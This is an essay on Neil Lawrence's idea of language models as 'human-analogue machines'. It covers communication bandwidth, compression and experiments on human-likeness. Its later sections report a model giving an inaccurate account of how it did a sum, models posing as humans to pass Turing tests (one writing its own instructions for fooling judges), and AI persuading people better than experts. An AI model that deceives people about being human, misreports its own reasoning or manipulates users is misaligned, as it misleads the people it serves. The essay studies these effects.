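# Neil Lawrence on large language models as human-analogue machines

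## Lawrence and the gap between human and machine communication

Neil Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. He calls large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, "human-analogue machines" because he thinks they have learned from human data an internal representation analogous to the one people reason with. He expects such machines to let people without technical training work closely with computers, but warns that they also create new ways to manipulate people. Both views build on his earlier argument that people communicate slowly compared with machines.

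Lawrence is the first holder of the Cambridge chair and leads ai@cam, the university's flagship AI programme. According to ai@cam's biography of him, he has worked on machine learning for more than 20 years and spent three years as Director of Machine Learning at Amazon. The title of his book *The Atomic Human* (Allen Lane, 2024) comes from Democritus's idea that repeatedly cutting matter eventually leaves a piece that cannot be divided. Lawrence asks whether an indivisible part of the human remains as machines take over one capability after another. He also has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder and chief scientist of Trent AI, a London company whose software looks for security flaws in AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding*, 2026). These agents are language models connected to tools so that they can act as well as answer.

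A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to give the one that really came next a higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, developers usually train the model further on conversations and tasks, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text.

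### Counting bits

Lawrence measures communication in bits, a unit that comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who worked on telephone networks at Bell Labs. Telling someone the result of one fair coin toss conveys one bit, and telling them the results of two tosses conveys two. In *AI and Security*, a talk at a Trent AI staff meeting, Lawrence (2025) uses Shannon's average of 12 bits per English word. A typical TEDx speaker says about 160 words a minute, which comes to 1,920 bits a minute, and Lawrence rounds this to 2,000. He puts communication between two machines at 600 billion bits a minute, 300 million times the human rate. He compares this to the ratio of the speed of light to walking pace, which is roughly the same. In the twenty minutes it takes to walk a kilometre or so, light could travel to the Sun and back.

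The machine figure is for a fast link of ten gigabits a second. The New York Times (2024) put the download rate of a typical American home at about 262 million bits a second, which would lower the ratio of machine to human speed to about 8 million. Machine communication is still far faster than human communication over any cable.

To show what it is like to have a narrow channel, Lawrence turns to Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*. In 1995, at the age of 43, Bauby suffered a stroke that left him mentally alert but unable to speak or to move anything except his left eyelid, a condition known as locked-in syndrome. He then wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*. As Lawrence tells it in *Leading with AI* (2025), a talk for bank executives, Bauby scanned through the alphabet and blinked at the letter he wanted. The letters ran E, S, A, R, I, N and so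 on, with the common ones first, which saved time. Each word took about two minutes, and the book took ten months at four hours a day. Twelve bits every two minutes is six bits a minute, about one 320th of the TEDx speaker's rate. (The 12 bits belong to English and Bauby wrote in French, but nothing hangs on that.)

Lawrence claims that everyone is in Bauby's position to some degree. A person computes a great deal but can communicate very little of it, and Lawrence calls this kind of intelligence "locked in".

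### The embodiment factor

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, turned the idea into a ratio:

embodiment factor = compute power ÷ communication bandwidth

Lawrence used an estimate that simulating a human brain would take a computer about an exaflop, or 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. For human communication, he rounded a published maximum of 60 bits a second up to 100. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a factor of 10^16. A desktop computer of the time performed about 10 billion operations a second and could send about a billion bits a second, so its factor was about 10. A high factor means the entity can share only a small fraction of what it computes.

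In his talks, Lawrence expresses the factor as the time it would take to communicate everything computed in one second. A table in his slides gives 5 billion years for an ordinary speaker and 15 trillion years for Bauby, but the text beneath it gives 15 billion years for an ordinary speaker.

The figures in the text are easy to reproduce. Lawrence says that simulating a brain would take a machine like the UK Met Office's supercomputer, which performs 16 billion billion calculations a second. Dividing that number by 2,000 bits a minute gives 8 × 10^15 minutes, or about 15 billion years. Dividing it by Bauby's six bits a minute gives about 5 trillion years. The 5 and the 15 were therefore most likely swapped in the table. A swap would also explain why the table's two entries differ by a factor of 3,000, when its own rates make an ordinary speaker only about 330 times faster than Bauby. The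 table's rounded figure for the brain, a billion billion calculations a second, doesn't account for the 5 billion years either, because it gives a little under one billion.

| Case | Calculations per second | Bits per minute | Time to communicate one second of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 2017 figures | 10^18 | 6,000 | about 320 million years |
| Speaker, rounded figures in the slides' table | 10^18 | 2,000 | about 950 million years |
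| Speaker, Met Office figure | 1.6 × 10^19 | 2,000 | about 15 billion years |
| Bauby, Met Office figure | 1.6 × 10^19 | 6 | about 5 trillion years |
| Computer, 2017 figures | 10^10 | 6 × 10^10 | 10 seconds |

These figures all use a rough convention that counts one calculation as one bit. The operations usually produce 64-bit numbers, so a stricter count might multiply every time in the table by 64, which would raise the speaker's time from 15 billion years to nearly a trillion. One could also argue for shorter times, since most intermediate results in a computation are predictable from others and carry little information of their own. The estimate for the brain is even less certain, because it describes the hardware that a simulation might need, and Lawrence concedes that nobody knows how the brain turns calculations into thoughts.

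Lawrence's argument does not depend on the exact number. Even if the brain estimate is a million times too high, the lowest figures in the table imply that a person would have to talk for three centuries to report one second of computation, whereas the longest time he gives for a computer is 20 minutes. The argument does depend on a particular meaning of "compute", and it is more open to challenge on that point.

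### How fast people think

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gathered measurements of human performance from nearly a century of research and found that most cluster around 10 bits a second. For speech, they start from the same 160 words a minute as Lawrence but arrive at 13 bits a second, while his figure of 2,000 bits a minute works out to about 33 bits a second.

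The difference arises because Lawrence counts 12 bits per word, while Zheng and Meister count five. Lawrence's figure evidently comes from Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), which calculated 11.82 bits per word from the frequencies of individual words, treating each word as independent of the one before. Shannon then measured how much context helps by asking people to guess a passage one letter at a time, much as developers now have language models guess the next fragment of text. In one passage, the reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly at the first attempt. Shannon estimated that a letter of English carries only about one bit when the reader knows up to 100 preceding letters. Zheng and Meister use that figure and count five letters to a word, which gives five bits per word.

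Lawrence's estimate of the rate of human speech is probably too high by a factor of about two and a half, though Zheng and Meister's table also lists an estimate of 39 bits a second from a study of 17 languages. A lower rate would, if anything, strengthen his argument, because slower speakers are more locked in.

Zheng and Meister's other results fit Lawrence's account less well. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder took in the cube's 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, and competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the obstacle, studying should take much less time than turning. Zheng and Meister find a similar rate in Twenty Questions, which involves hardly any movement. A player who can pick any of a million things in a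 few seconds is choosing at 10 bits a second or less.

"Compute" could mean two things. If it means everything the nervous system does, the gap is as vast as Lawrence says. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light receptors in a single eye at 1.6 billion bits a second, and the rate that guides behaviour at about 10. Lawrence does mean this at least some of the time. In *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, another of his talks, he specifies the firing of neurons underneath conscious thought. But the force of the comparison with Bauby comes from the other meaning, the thoughts a person has ready and cannot get out. Bauby had such thoughts but could communicate only a tenth of a bit a second with his eyelid. If he was thinking at the ordinary 10, he thought about a hundred times faster than he could communicate. For a healthy speaker, the ratio is close to one to one.

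People may have a faster inner stream that experiments of this sort miss. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a discussion of brain implants, treats that as an open empirical question but doubts the popular picture of a quick brain held back by a slow body. Jiang attributes the low rate to counting only high-level choices. Someone solving a cube decides to turn a face, and the rest, which depends on the muscles, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism, isn't counted.

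### Reading minds through a narrow channel

Jiang argues that language works in a similar way. Two speakers already share a language, a history and a situation, so a short sentence is enough to refer to what they both know and update it. This supports Lawrence's claim that few bits pass between people and the listener has to supply the rest, whichever meaning of "compute" one prefers. That claim is the part of his theory that matters most for his later views on language models.

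Lawrence infers that people supply it by modelling one another. A speaker needs some idea of what the listener knows and how they will take what is said, and the listener interprets the words through their own idea of the speaker. His best illustration is a scene described to him by the playwright Beau Willimon. A man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa because her mother is seriously ill. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she now knows that he knows. Neither has spoken, and almost no information in Shannon's sense has passed between them. An observer without a model of the couple would learn only that someone wanted a hot drink.

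The habit persists even when the other party has no mind to model. Lawrence says people attribute human motives to dogs, cats and cars, and do the same with computers, assuming that a machine shares their aims and constraints. In his account, this anthropomorphism is a drawback of a skill that people cannot do without.

The explanation is plausible, but the arithmetic does not establish it. In the 2017 paper, Lawrence extends the bandwidth constraint to other animals. A cat also computes far more than it can communicate, yet cats do not model other minds as extensively as humans do. A high embodiment factor may be a reason to model other minds, but it cannot fully explain why humans do it so much.

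### System Zero

In the same 2017 paper, Lawrence also warns about manipulation by machines that nobody would mistake for a person. He begins with a common division in psychology between fast, largely unconscious thinking, which Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and slow, deliberate thinking, which he calls System 2. Jonathan Haidt compares the first to an elephant and the second to its rider, who plans the day while the elephant mostly goes where it likes. Lawrence adds a "System Zero" underneath the elephant, by which he means the algorithms that select adverts, articles and suggested friends.

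These algorithms record what people do and fit mathematical models to the records. They also run trials on millions of users to see which screen layout gets more clicks. Someone scrolling in a hurry tends to pick whatever confirms an opinion they already hold, the algorithm offers more of it, and eventually that person belongs to a community where false news goes unquestioned. This can happen without anyone planning it. Lawrence objects that the system responds to people's hasty choices rather than to what they would want on reflection.

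The low bandwidth of human communication used to protect people's freedom, because others could never learn all of their motives. Mass data collection gets around this limit through a much wider channel. Skill at modelling other minds is no defence, because an advert-ranking algorithm never appears as a character whose motives people might suspect. People therefore overlook its influence, even though they see too much mind in machines that seem to address them.

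This led Lawrence to his main conclusion, that people should fear non-sentient intelligence rather than sentient intelligence. His argument explains well how harm can come about without intention, but it offers little evidence that algorithms were steering people on a large scale. The paper reports no experiment, and the study it cites to show that people are predictable from their digital records does not show that anyone's behaviour was changed. Lawrence also draws too sharp a contrast with sentient machines. He cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the fear of a sentient entity with goals unlike ours, but Bostrom's argument depends on a machine's capabilities and goals and would hold even if the machine felt nothing.

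Lawrence's proposed remedies included a wider understanding of privacy, better research on human biases, and giving machines a "sentient aspect". He used "sentient" in an unusual sense, to mean self-aware enough to explain and justify decisions in terms people understand. People could then picture the machine as one more actor and deal with it accordingly. The systems he was describing in 2017 ranked adverts and recognised faces, and could not have offered such an explanation. A language model will produce one in fluent English on request, but it may not match what the model computed.

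## Why Lawrence calls language models human-analogue machines

In 2017 Lawrence wanted machines that could explain themselves in terms people understand. Six years later, chatbots could at least talk in those terms, and he called them "human-analogue machines" after an older kind of computer, the analogue computer.

### Water, gears and gunnery

An analogue computer works by analogy. The states of its parts correspond to the states of another system, so an operator can learn about that system by watching the machine. Lawrence's usual example, in *AI and Security* and other talks, is the MONIAC, which the economist Bill Phillips completed in 1949 at the London School of Economics. Because money and water both flow, Phillips used water to represent money. Water ran from a treasury tank at the top, through pipes, valves and floats, into lower tanks for spending such as health and education.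 Phillips meant the machine for teaching, but it also turned out to be a useful simulator of the British economy.

Wartime gunnery gave Lawrence a second example. A naval gun crew fires from a moving deck at a moving target, and the computers that aimed the guns used gears and cams to hold the quantities that mattered, such as the ship's speed and the inclination between the two ships. Other analogue machines used electrical circuits. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current in a simple circuit obey equations of the same form:

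m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = F(t)

L·q″ + R·q′ + (1/C)·q = V(t)

In the first line, m is the mass, c the friction, k the stiffness of the spring, x the position of the weight and F the force on it. In the second, the electric charge q corresponds to x, the inductance L to the mass, the resistance R to the friction, one over the capacitance C to the stiffness and the voltage V to the force. An engineer who wants to know how the weight will settle can build the circuit and measure it instead.

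The physicist Donald MacKay worked on radar and computers for aiming guns during the war, then did a PhD at King's College London as people began calling the new digital machines "electronic brains". MacKay was sure the brain was not a digital computer, and he did not think it was an analogue computer in the conventional sense either. The question of what else it could be drew him into brain research. He told the story in his 1986 Gifford Lectures, published as *Behind the Eye*.

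Lawrence thinks that modern neural networks also fit neither description. They run on digital hardware, but they do not reach their conclusions by applying logic directly to digital states, and they contain no tank or gear that represents a quantity in the outside world. This alone is little evidence that the networks resemble brains, since a piano is neither a digital nor an analogue computer either. The case for a resemblance has to rest on what the networks learn.

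### Compression and the feature space

In October 2023, Lawrence, in *The Atomic Human*, a talk to a Cambridge student society that shares its title with the book, defined a human-analogue machine as one that has created a feature space analogous to the one the brain uses to reason. A feature space is an internal representation in which related things lie close together. His slides for a lecture series at St Andrews the following March give the standard equations for a small network:

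h₁ = φ(W₁x)

h₂ = φ(W₂h₁)

h₃ = φ(W₃h₂)

f = w₄ᵀh₃

The input x is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the previous list by a table of weights, W, and applies a simple function, φ, to the results. The output f is a weighted sum of the last list, h₃. Training adjusts the weights, which determine which inputs end up with similar lists. Language models have many more layers and let the words in a passage affect one another's lists, but they build a representation in the same general way. In a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) describes words as points in a space of very many dimensions, where related meanings cluster during training.

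Lawrence expects this space to resemble ours because of compression. He says one way to make a human-analogue machine is to have it try to compress all the text people have written by predicting each piece from the ones before. Prediction and compression are the same task, because the better a model predicts the text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a good code can store that word in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a word with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten.

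Lawrence is fond of the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". It carries 72 bits at 12 bits a word, and readers supply the grief themselves because they know what it is to be human. One can extend the example to compression. People have written a great deal about loss, and a model will predict their words better if it internally represents what a reader would infer. Lawrence concludes that a machine able to reconstruct human text "necessarily must" have some aspects analogous to our understanding.

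"Necessarily" is too strong, because compression rewards a model for matching what people write, however it does so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The model had learned how people write about addition, but it had learned to add by a different method.

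### Reconstruction and first principles

Lawrence argues that language models observe through data how people have made decisions and reconstruct that process. He uses the term to distinguish them from machines that work out intelligent decisions from first principles, which he calls the rational approach. An older chess program starts with the rules and a way of scoring positions, and searches for the best move. A language model asked for advice on a difficult letter has no such rules to start from, so it draws on the many difficult letters in its training data.

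He describes machine learning as "more empiricist than rational". The philosopher Buckner, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, also classes deep learning as an empiricist approach that favours nurture over nature, and argues that its successes support a moderate form of empiricism. Lawrence adds that the data are a product of evolution. People wrote the text with evolved brains, so a machine that learns from it can pick up some of what evolution gave them without having evolved. This explains how a network that begins with random weights can end up sounding so much like a person.

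Lawrence developed the idea before he used the term "human-analogue machine". In *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap*, written while he was still at Amazon, Lawrence (2019) said that the field had achieved a breakthrough in emulating intelligence but was nowhere near understanding human intelligence. His Strachey Lecture at Oxford in May 2023 included the argument about feature spaces, but not the term. He was using the term by 21 July, in *What is the Future for Probability in the Era of Generative AI?* (Lawrence, 2023), where a slide headed "Human Analogue Machine" comes straight after a quotation from MacKay. In the St Andrews slides of March 2024, Lawrence set out the full sequence of MONIAC, MacKay, gun control and human-analogue machine under the heading "How LLMs are Different". His book, published that summer, discusses the subject mainly on pages 343 to 347, and Lawrence (2026) still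 refers readers to those pages in the slides for a talk to the Bedford Skeptics.

The term has never been very precise. The Spectator's *AI is both liberating and enslaving us* (2024), a review of the book, applies it to driverless cars, and Lawrence's notes of 2025 include systems that reproduce the way people classify images. Those systems learn from human judgements, but they cannot hold a conversation, and Lawrence gives conversation as the sign of the new feature space.

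He also compares language models with the Apollo guidance computer. When Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon, he moved a stick, as he had done for years as a test pilot. In older aircraft, the stick was connected directly to the control surfaces. On the lunar module, as Lawrence explained at Oxford, the computer fired the thrusters. Armstrong still felt in control, and he was in control of the things he cared about.

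This analogy differs from the MONIAC. Phillips's tanks had to behave like the economy to be useful, whereas the Apollo computer did not have to resemble an aeroplane inside, so long as the stick responded as a pilot expected. Lawrence uses the word "analogue" for both, and the difference matters for testing his theory. A language model could give people a comfortable way to work with computers, which is the use he has in mind, even if its feature space were nothing like people's.

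### Testing the resemblance

Phillips knew what each tank stood for because he had chosen its meaning himself. Nobody assigned meanings to the features in a language model, so researchers have to find any correspondence between those features and human thought by experiment.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Some models worked from text alone, and others could also take in pictures. The researchers used 4.7 million answers to map 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions, placing objects close together if the models tended to pair them. The objects clustered much as they do in maps made from people's answers, and the researchers could interpret the dimensions. The maps also corresponded to activity in areas of the human brain that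 respond to faces, bodies and places.

This supports Lawrence's view, but the researchers made the maps from the models' answers, not from the lists of numbers inside the models. Two systems can sort the same objects in the same way for different reasons, as the example of addition shows.

Binz, Akata, Bethge and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, came closer to building what Lawrence describes. They took Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing cognitive models. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the structure of the task itself.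 Its internal activity also matched recordings of human brain activity more closely after the extra training, which used only choices.

Centaur is a human-analogue machine in the most literal sense, because it is trained to reproduce decisions people have made. But its improvement with this training also means that ordinary text had not taught it everything it could learn about how people decide. A machine may also predict a choice without arriving at it as a person would, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse with a model in which the Sun goes round the Earth.

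Together, the studies make it likely that language models group everyday things much as people do. They are weaker evidence about how models or people get from one thought to the next, which matters because Lawrence's definition is about the space people use to reason.

### New mathematics

At Oxford in 2023, Lawrence said that language models only interpolate, and explained this with two weather maps from June 1944. Forecasters then estimated the weather between stations. The Germans had few stations to the west, where the weather was coming from, so they missed the break in the storm that the Allies had spotted. Rommel went home for his wife's birthday just before the invasion. Modern forecasts can extrapolate days ahead because they use the physics of the atmosphere. Lawrence thought ChatGPT interpolated as the 1944 forecasters did. In his view, its data gave it a feature space in which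 interpolation worked, and even its apparent reasoning emerged from that.

Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by one of its models, with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles about colouring a network of points. Each link has a rule for which colour at one end goes with which colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find. But if a few rules must be broken, the conjecture says that with enough colours it is NP-hard to tell a network where almost all the rules can hold from one where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It follows that for many practical problems, even slightly better approximations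 than the standard ones are NP-hard to find.

Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. If so, the machine had no human version of it to reconstruct.

Part of the explanation may be how developers now train models to reason. After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a proof in a formal language. The model makes many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the successful ones more likely, whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way. This training gives the model information that human text does not contain about which of its own attempts worked. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2025) trained a model this way without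 first training it on worked examples of reasoning, and its score on a competition for American school students rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Lawrence's theory suggests a good reply, though he has not made it about this proof. He claimed that the machines reconstruct the process by which people decide, and a process can lead to results that nobody has reached before. The MONIAC could show the effects of a budget that no chancellor had tried. Mathematicians also learn their methods from other people's proofs before they find new proofs, so a machine that had learned how they search could plausibly do the same.

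The reply defends the name but weakens the rest of the argument. A proof checker works from axioms and rules, not from data about how people decide. A model trained on its results is therefore partly learning from first principles, which Lawrence said these machines did not do. The longer such training continues, the less we can infer about how the model thinks from its human origin. If "interpolation" includes a completely new construction in a field that had been stuck on the problem for two decades, it also includes most of what mathematicians do.

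His lecture also made a narrower point, which the proof does not affect. He showed the audience a speech about language models that ChatGPT had written in the voice of Shakespeare's Mercutio. He said the model could imitate Mercutio but could not predict what living people would do once they had such a tool, so we would have to wait and see.

### Do the machines know who we are?

A harder problem is that Lawrence's own notes seem to conflict about how well machines understand people. *AI and Security* (September 2025) explains the human-analogue machine at length, yet a few pages earlier Lawrence writes that our computers "don't have a complex internal model of who we are", do not understand the human condition and are poor at predicting our moods. Later in the same notes, he refers to machines with an understanding of human cultural context.

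The first passage was probably written before language models became good. It places the Met Office's supercomputer "here in Exeter", which is odd for a London company's staff meeting and suggests that Lawrence reused it from an earlier talk. "Computers" could also mean ordinary digital computers, since he draws the human-analogue machine as standing between them and us. Neither explanation makes the passage true of language models. People spend much of their time reasoning about one another, so a feature space analogous to theirs would have to contain a great deal about people.

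A more interesting defence distinguishes knowledge of people in general from knowledge of the person at the keyboard. A model may have learned a lot about how couples behave when a parent is ill and still have no information about this couple beyond what one of them has typed. The man who put the kettle on in Willimon's scene could draw on years of shared life. Lawrence also insists that a machine's circumstances differ from ours. He told his Oxford audience that limitations are at the core of human intelligence and that a machine will never have the same ones built in. On this reading, a language model shares many of our concepts but not our situation. That position is consistent and probably the one he should hold.

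Lawrence gives the name "the great AI fallacy" to the belief that machines will adapt to people, when every earlier kind of automation made people adapt to it. At Oxford he still thought it a fallacy, "but maybe I'm wrong". Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, quotes a passage from the book in which he sees the first glimpses of machines that do adapt, and asks how we would stop a machine that understood us better from manipulating us.

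Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further than Lawrence. In *Do large language models understand us?* (2021), he argued that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". He thinks much of intelligence consists of dialogue and so requires a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. If a machine passes every test of understanding that anyone can devise, the claim that it still doesn't understand can't be tested. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that researchers have long had to judge animals and infants in a similar way.

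Agüera y Arcas requires less of the machine than Lawrence does. For him, how Claude adds 36 and 59 doesn't matter, as long as it can add and discuss addition sensibly. Lawrence's definition refers to what happens inside the machine, so a model that behaved exactly like a person might still not be a human-analogue machine.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor takes the opposing view in *The AI Mirror* (2024), where she compares these systems to mirrors made out of human data. She argues that AI produces an image of human thought without thinking, just as a mirror produces an image of a face without having one. AI also reflects the past and its prejudices, and she fears that people who consult it about what to do next will keep repeating themselves. Lawrence cites the book approvingly, next to a drawing about society's narcissistic obsession with its own intelligence, and his remark about Mercutio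 is close to her view.

Lawrence's comparison to an analogue machine is nevertheless a better description of what language models now do than a mirror is, because a mirror shows only what is in front of it. With the MONIAC, Phillips could open a valve to try out a policy that no government had adopted and watch where the water went.

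## Trust and manipulation in controlled experiments

A language model is easier to misjudge than the MONIAC, because it answers in sentences like a person's. Lawrence warns that this fluency hides how differently the machine works, so people misjudge how far to trust it. He also warns that a machine that has learned human culture can use that knowledge to manipulate people. In *AI and Security*, he describes the danger of machines that undermine our autonomy or exploit our "cognitive foibles". His example is "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for machines that pose as human and fool people into acting on that belief.

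The two warnings describe problems that can occur separately. Someone may trust a machine too much even while knowing it is a machine, and a counterfeit person may fool someone while telling them only the truth. Recent experiments mostly concern the second warning. Lawrence makes his fullest case for the first in a position paper that reports no experiment.

### An eye instead of a mind

Robinson and Lawrence (2025), in *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs*, object to the common picture of language models as minds, partly because the metaphor people use affects what they do next. Researchers who picture a mind give the model an IQ test designed for humans, while those who picture a "blurry JPEG of the web", as the writer Ted Chiang does, ask what the compression lost. Picturing a mind also suggests an agency that the machine lacks, and makes it harder to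 tell its useful answers from its hallucinations, the false statements it makes up to fill a gap.

A language model also has no "social stake" in the way a person does. Robinson and Lawrence add little beyond saying that the model can emulate human ideas without originating them as humans do, but an example can fill in the argument. A doctor who gives careless advice may lose patients or a licence, and may feel guilty, and patients rely on that when a doctor sounds sure. A model can sound equally sure but has nothing to lose. The company selling it has a stake, but more in the product's reputation than in any one conversation.

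No one can audit all of the model's processing. By Lawrence's figures, a person taking in 2,000 bits a minute would need about 570 years to follow one minute of communication between machines. Users therefore struggle to tell whether a model has misrepresented a document they gave it, or how it has weighed that document against everything else it learned.

This alone does not set machines apart, since nobody can audit a doctor's brain either. Robinson and Lawrence draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who distinguished transparency from trust in *A Question of Trust* (2002). People come to trust one another by asking for a few telling pieces of information and judging them, and receiving everything available doesn't help. With a language model, it is hard to know what to ask for. It will give a plausible answer even about its own reasoning, as Claude did when it described carrying the one.

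Robinson and Lawrence liken the model to an eye. The eye sees fine detail in only a small part of the scene and jumps from place to place in movements called saccades, but people still have the impression of seeing everything at once. They can miss a large change in front of them if a brief disruption covers it. A language model similarly seems to grasp a wide context while filling in what it lacks. In this comparison, a hallucination corresponds to a visual illusion.

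People can correct an illusion by looking again. MacKay called the eye "a giant hand that samples the outside world", and in his view the world itself serves as the memory. Someone reading a model's answer can't look again in this way unless something outside the conversation anchors it. Robinson and Lawrence illustrate the danger with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three beams that seem to meet at right angles, where every corner looks right but the whole object is impossible. In a badly anchored conversation, each reply can follow sensibly from the last while the whole makes no sense, and a user who checks one reply at a time won't notice.

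Their example of a good anchor is the Equational Theories project, a collaboration that used the proof checker Lean to work out which laws in a branch of algebra imply which others. The mathematicians broke a proof into steps, and different people turned each step into formal code. The formal proof gave everyone the same fixed reference, and Lean accepted or rejected each step regardless of the contributor's confidence or charm. Few conversations have a comparable check. For example, someone who asks a model whether to forgive a brother can't use Lean to verify the answer.

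Robinson and Lawrence object to their own comparison on the grounds that the eye may be a poor guide to a problem 100,000 times larger. They estimate that the visual field offers about 30 billion bits a second and the optic nerve carries about 10 million, a reduction of 3,000 to one, whereas the ratio between machine and human communication is 300 million to one. But their calculation for vision stops at the optic nerve, while the one for machines continues to human speech. Extending the vision calculation to the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister found in behaviour gives a reduction of about three billion to one, which is larger than the ratio for machines.

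Their other objection is harder to answer. A visual scene has three dimensions and obeys the laws of light, so what surrounds a gap is a good guide to what is in it. Written knowledge probably has many more dimensions and no such laws. They reply that experiments will show whether the metaphor is useful. That is fair for a position paper, but it leaves the claim about misplaced trust untested.

### Seeing people who aren't there

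In slides from November 2024, Lawrence hopes that people can form a suitable "psychological representation" of the machine, which might help them deal with systems that nobody can explain. The experiment he cites most often suggests that people will form a representation whether or not it is suitable. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of simple moving shapes. Lawrence says viewers attributed motives and even emotions to the shapes based only on their sizes and movements.

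The film supports what Lawrence says about anthropomorphism, but it does not show that likeness to humans causes the trouble. If people can see a triangle as a bully, they can anthropomorphize a machine that has no human-like feature space. Unlike the triangle, a language model can keep up the impression when someone questions it.

Alan Turing proposed a test of this ability in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time.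 They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, 23% of the time. In a second experiment with 205 people and 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 59% of the time.

The judges mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and questions about human experience were among the least effective at identifying the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that such answers are easy to imitate because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face. This is close to Lawrence's view that the models' ability to imitate people comes from compressing human text.

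Models have needed a persona to pass as human, and Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that they may not be able to work out for themselves what appearing human takes. A test in Finland that same month suggests that a newer model can. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as a person. The instructions included leaving sentences unfinished, forgetting details and avoiding "continual friendly validation". After at least three questions each, 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided.

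Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell human from machine. The judges knew Finnish well, but their mistakes show that they had an outdated idea of what a machine could do with it. Written and spoken Finnish differ a great deal, and in 23 of the judgements they made during the games, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice and wrong 15 times.

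Imitation is less reliable outside anonymous text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test using spoken dialogues, human judges were correct about 73% of the time. It is also harder to establish that a model can imitate a particular person. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues gave a model ten years of one researcher's messages and had it chat with 20 of that researcher's friends and colleagues. These participants picked the real person over the model in 13 of 20 rounds, and the model over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite 19 studies in which models given over 500 of a person's survey answers predicted that person's other responses only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20. This fits the suggestion that a model can contain a lot of information about people in general without containing much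 about the individual it is talking to.

Machines can therefore pass as people, at least as strangers in a text chat. The tests do not show what people would do after being fooled. Jones and Bergen also describe a slower harm, in which imitations devalue real conversation the way forged notes devalue a currency. That could happen even if no machine ever defrauded anyone, but neither they nor Lawrence have measured it.

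### What makes a machine persuasive

The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (December 2024) found no evidence that language models were much more persuasive than human experts. There is now good evidence that they are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table compares the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

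| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI slowed to human speed | about 10 |
| AI at full speed | about 13 |

The slowed AI matters most for Lawrence's theory. To match the debaters, the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words, sent after about a minute and a half. It then did no better than the coached debaters. People rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the fast version, but the fast version persuaded them more. If the AI's advantage came from seeming human, slowing it down should have helped.

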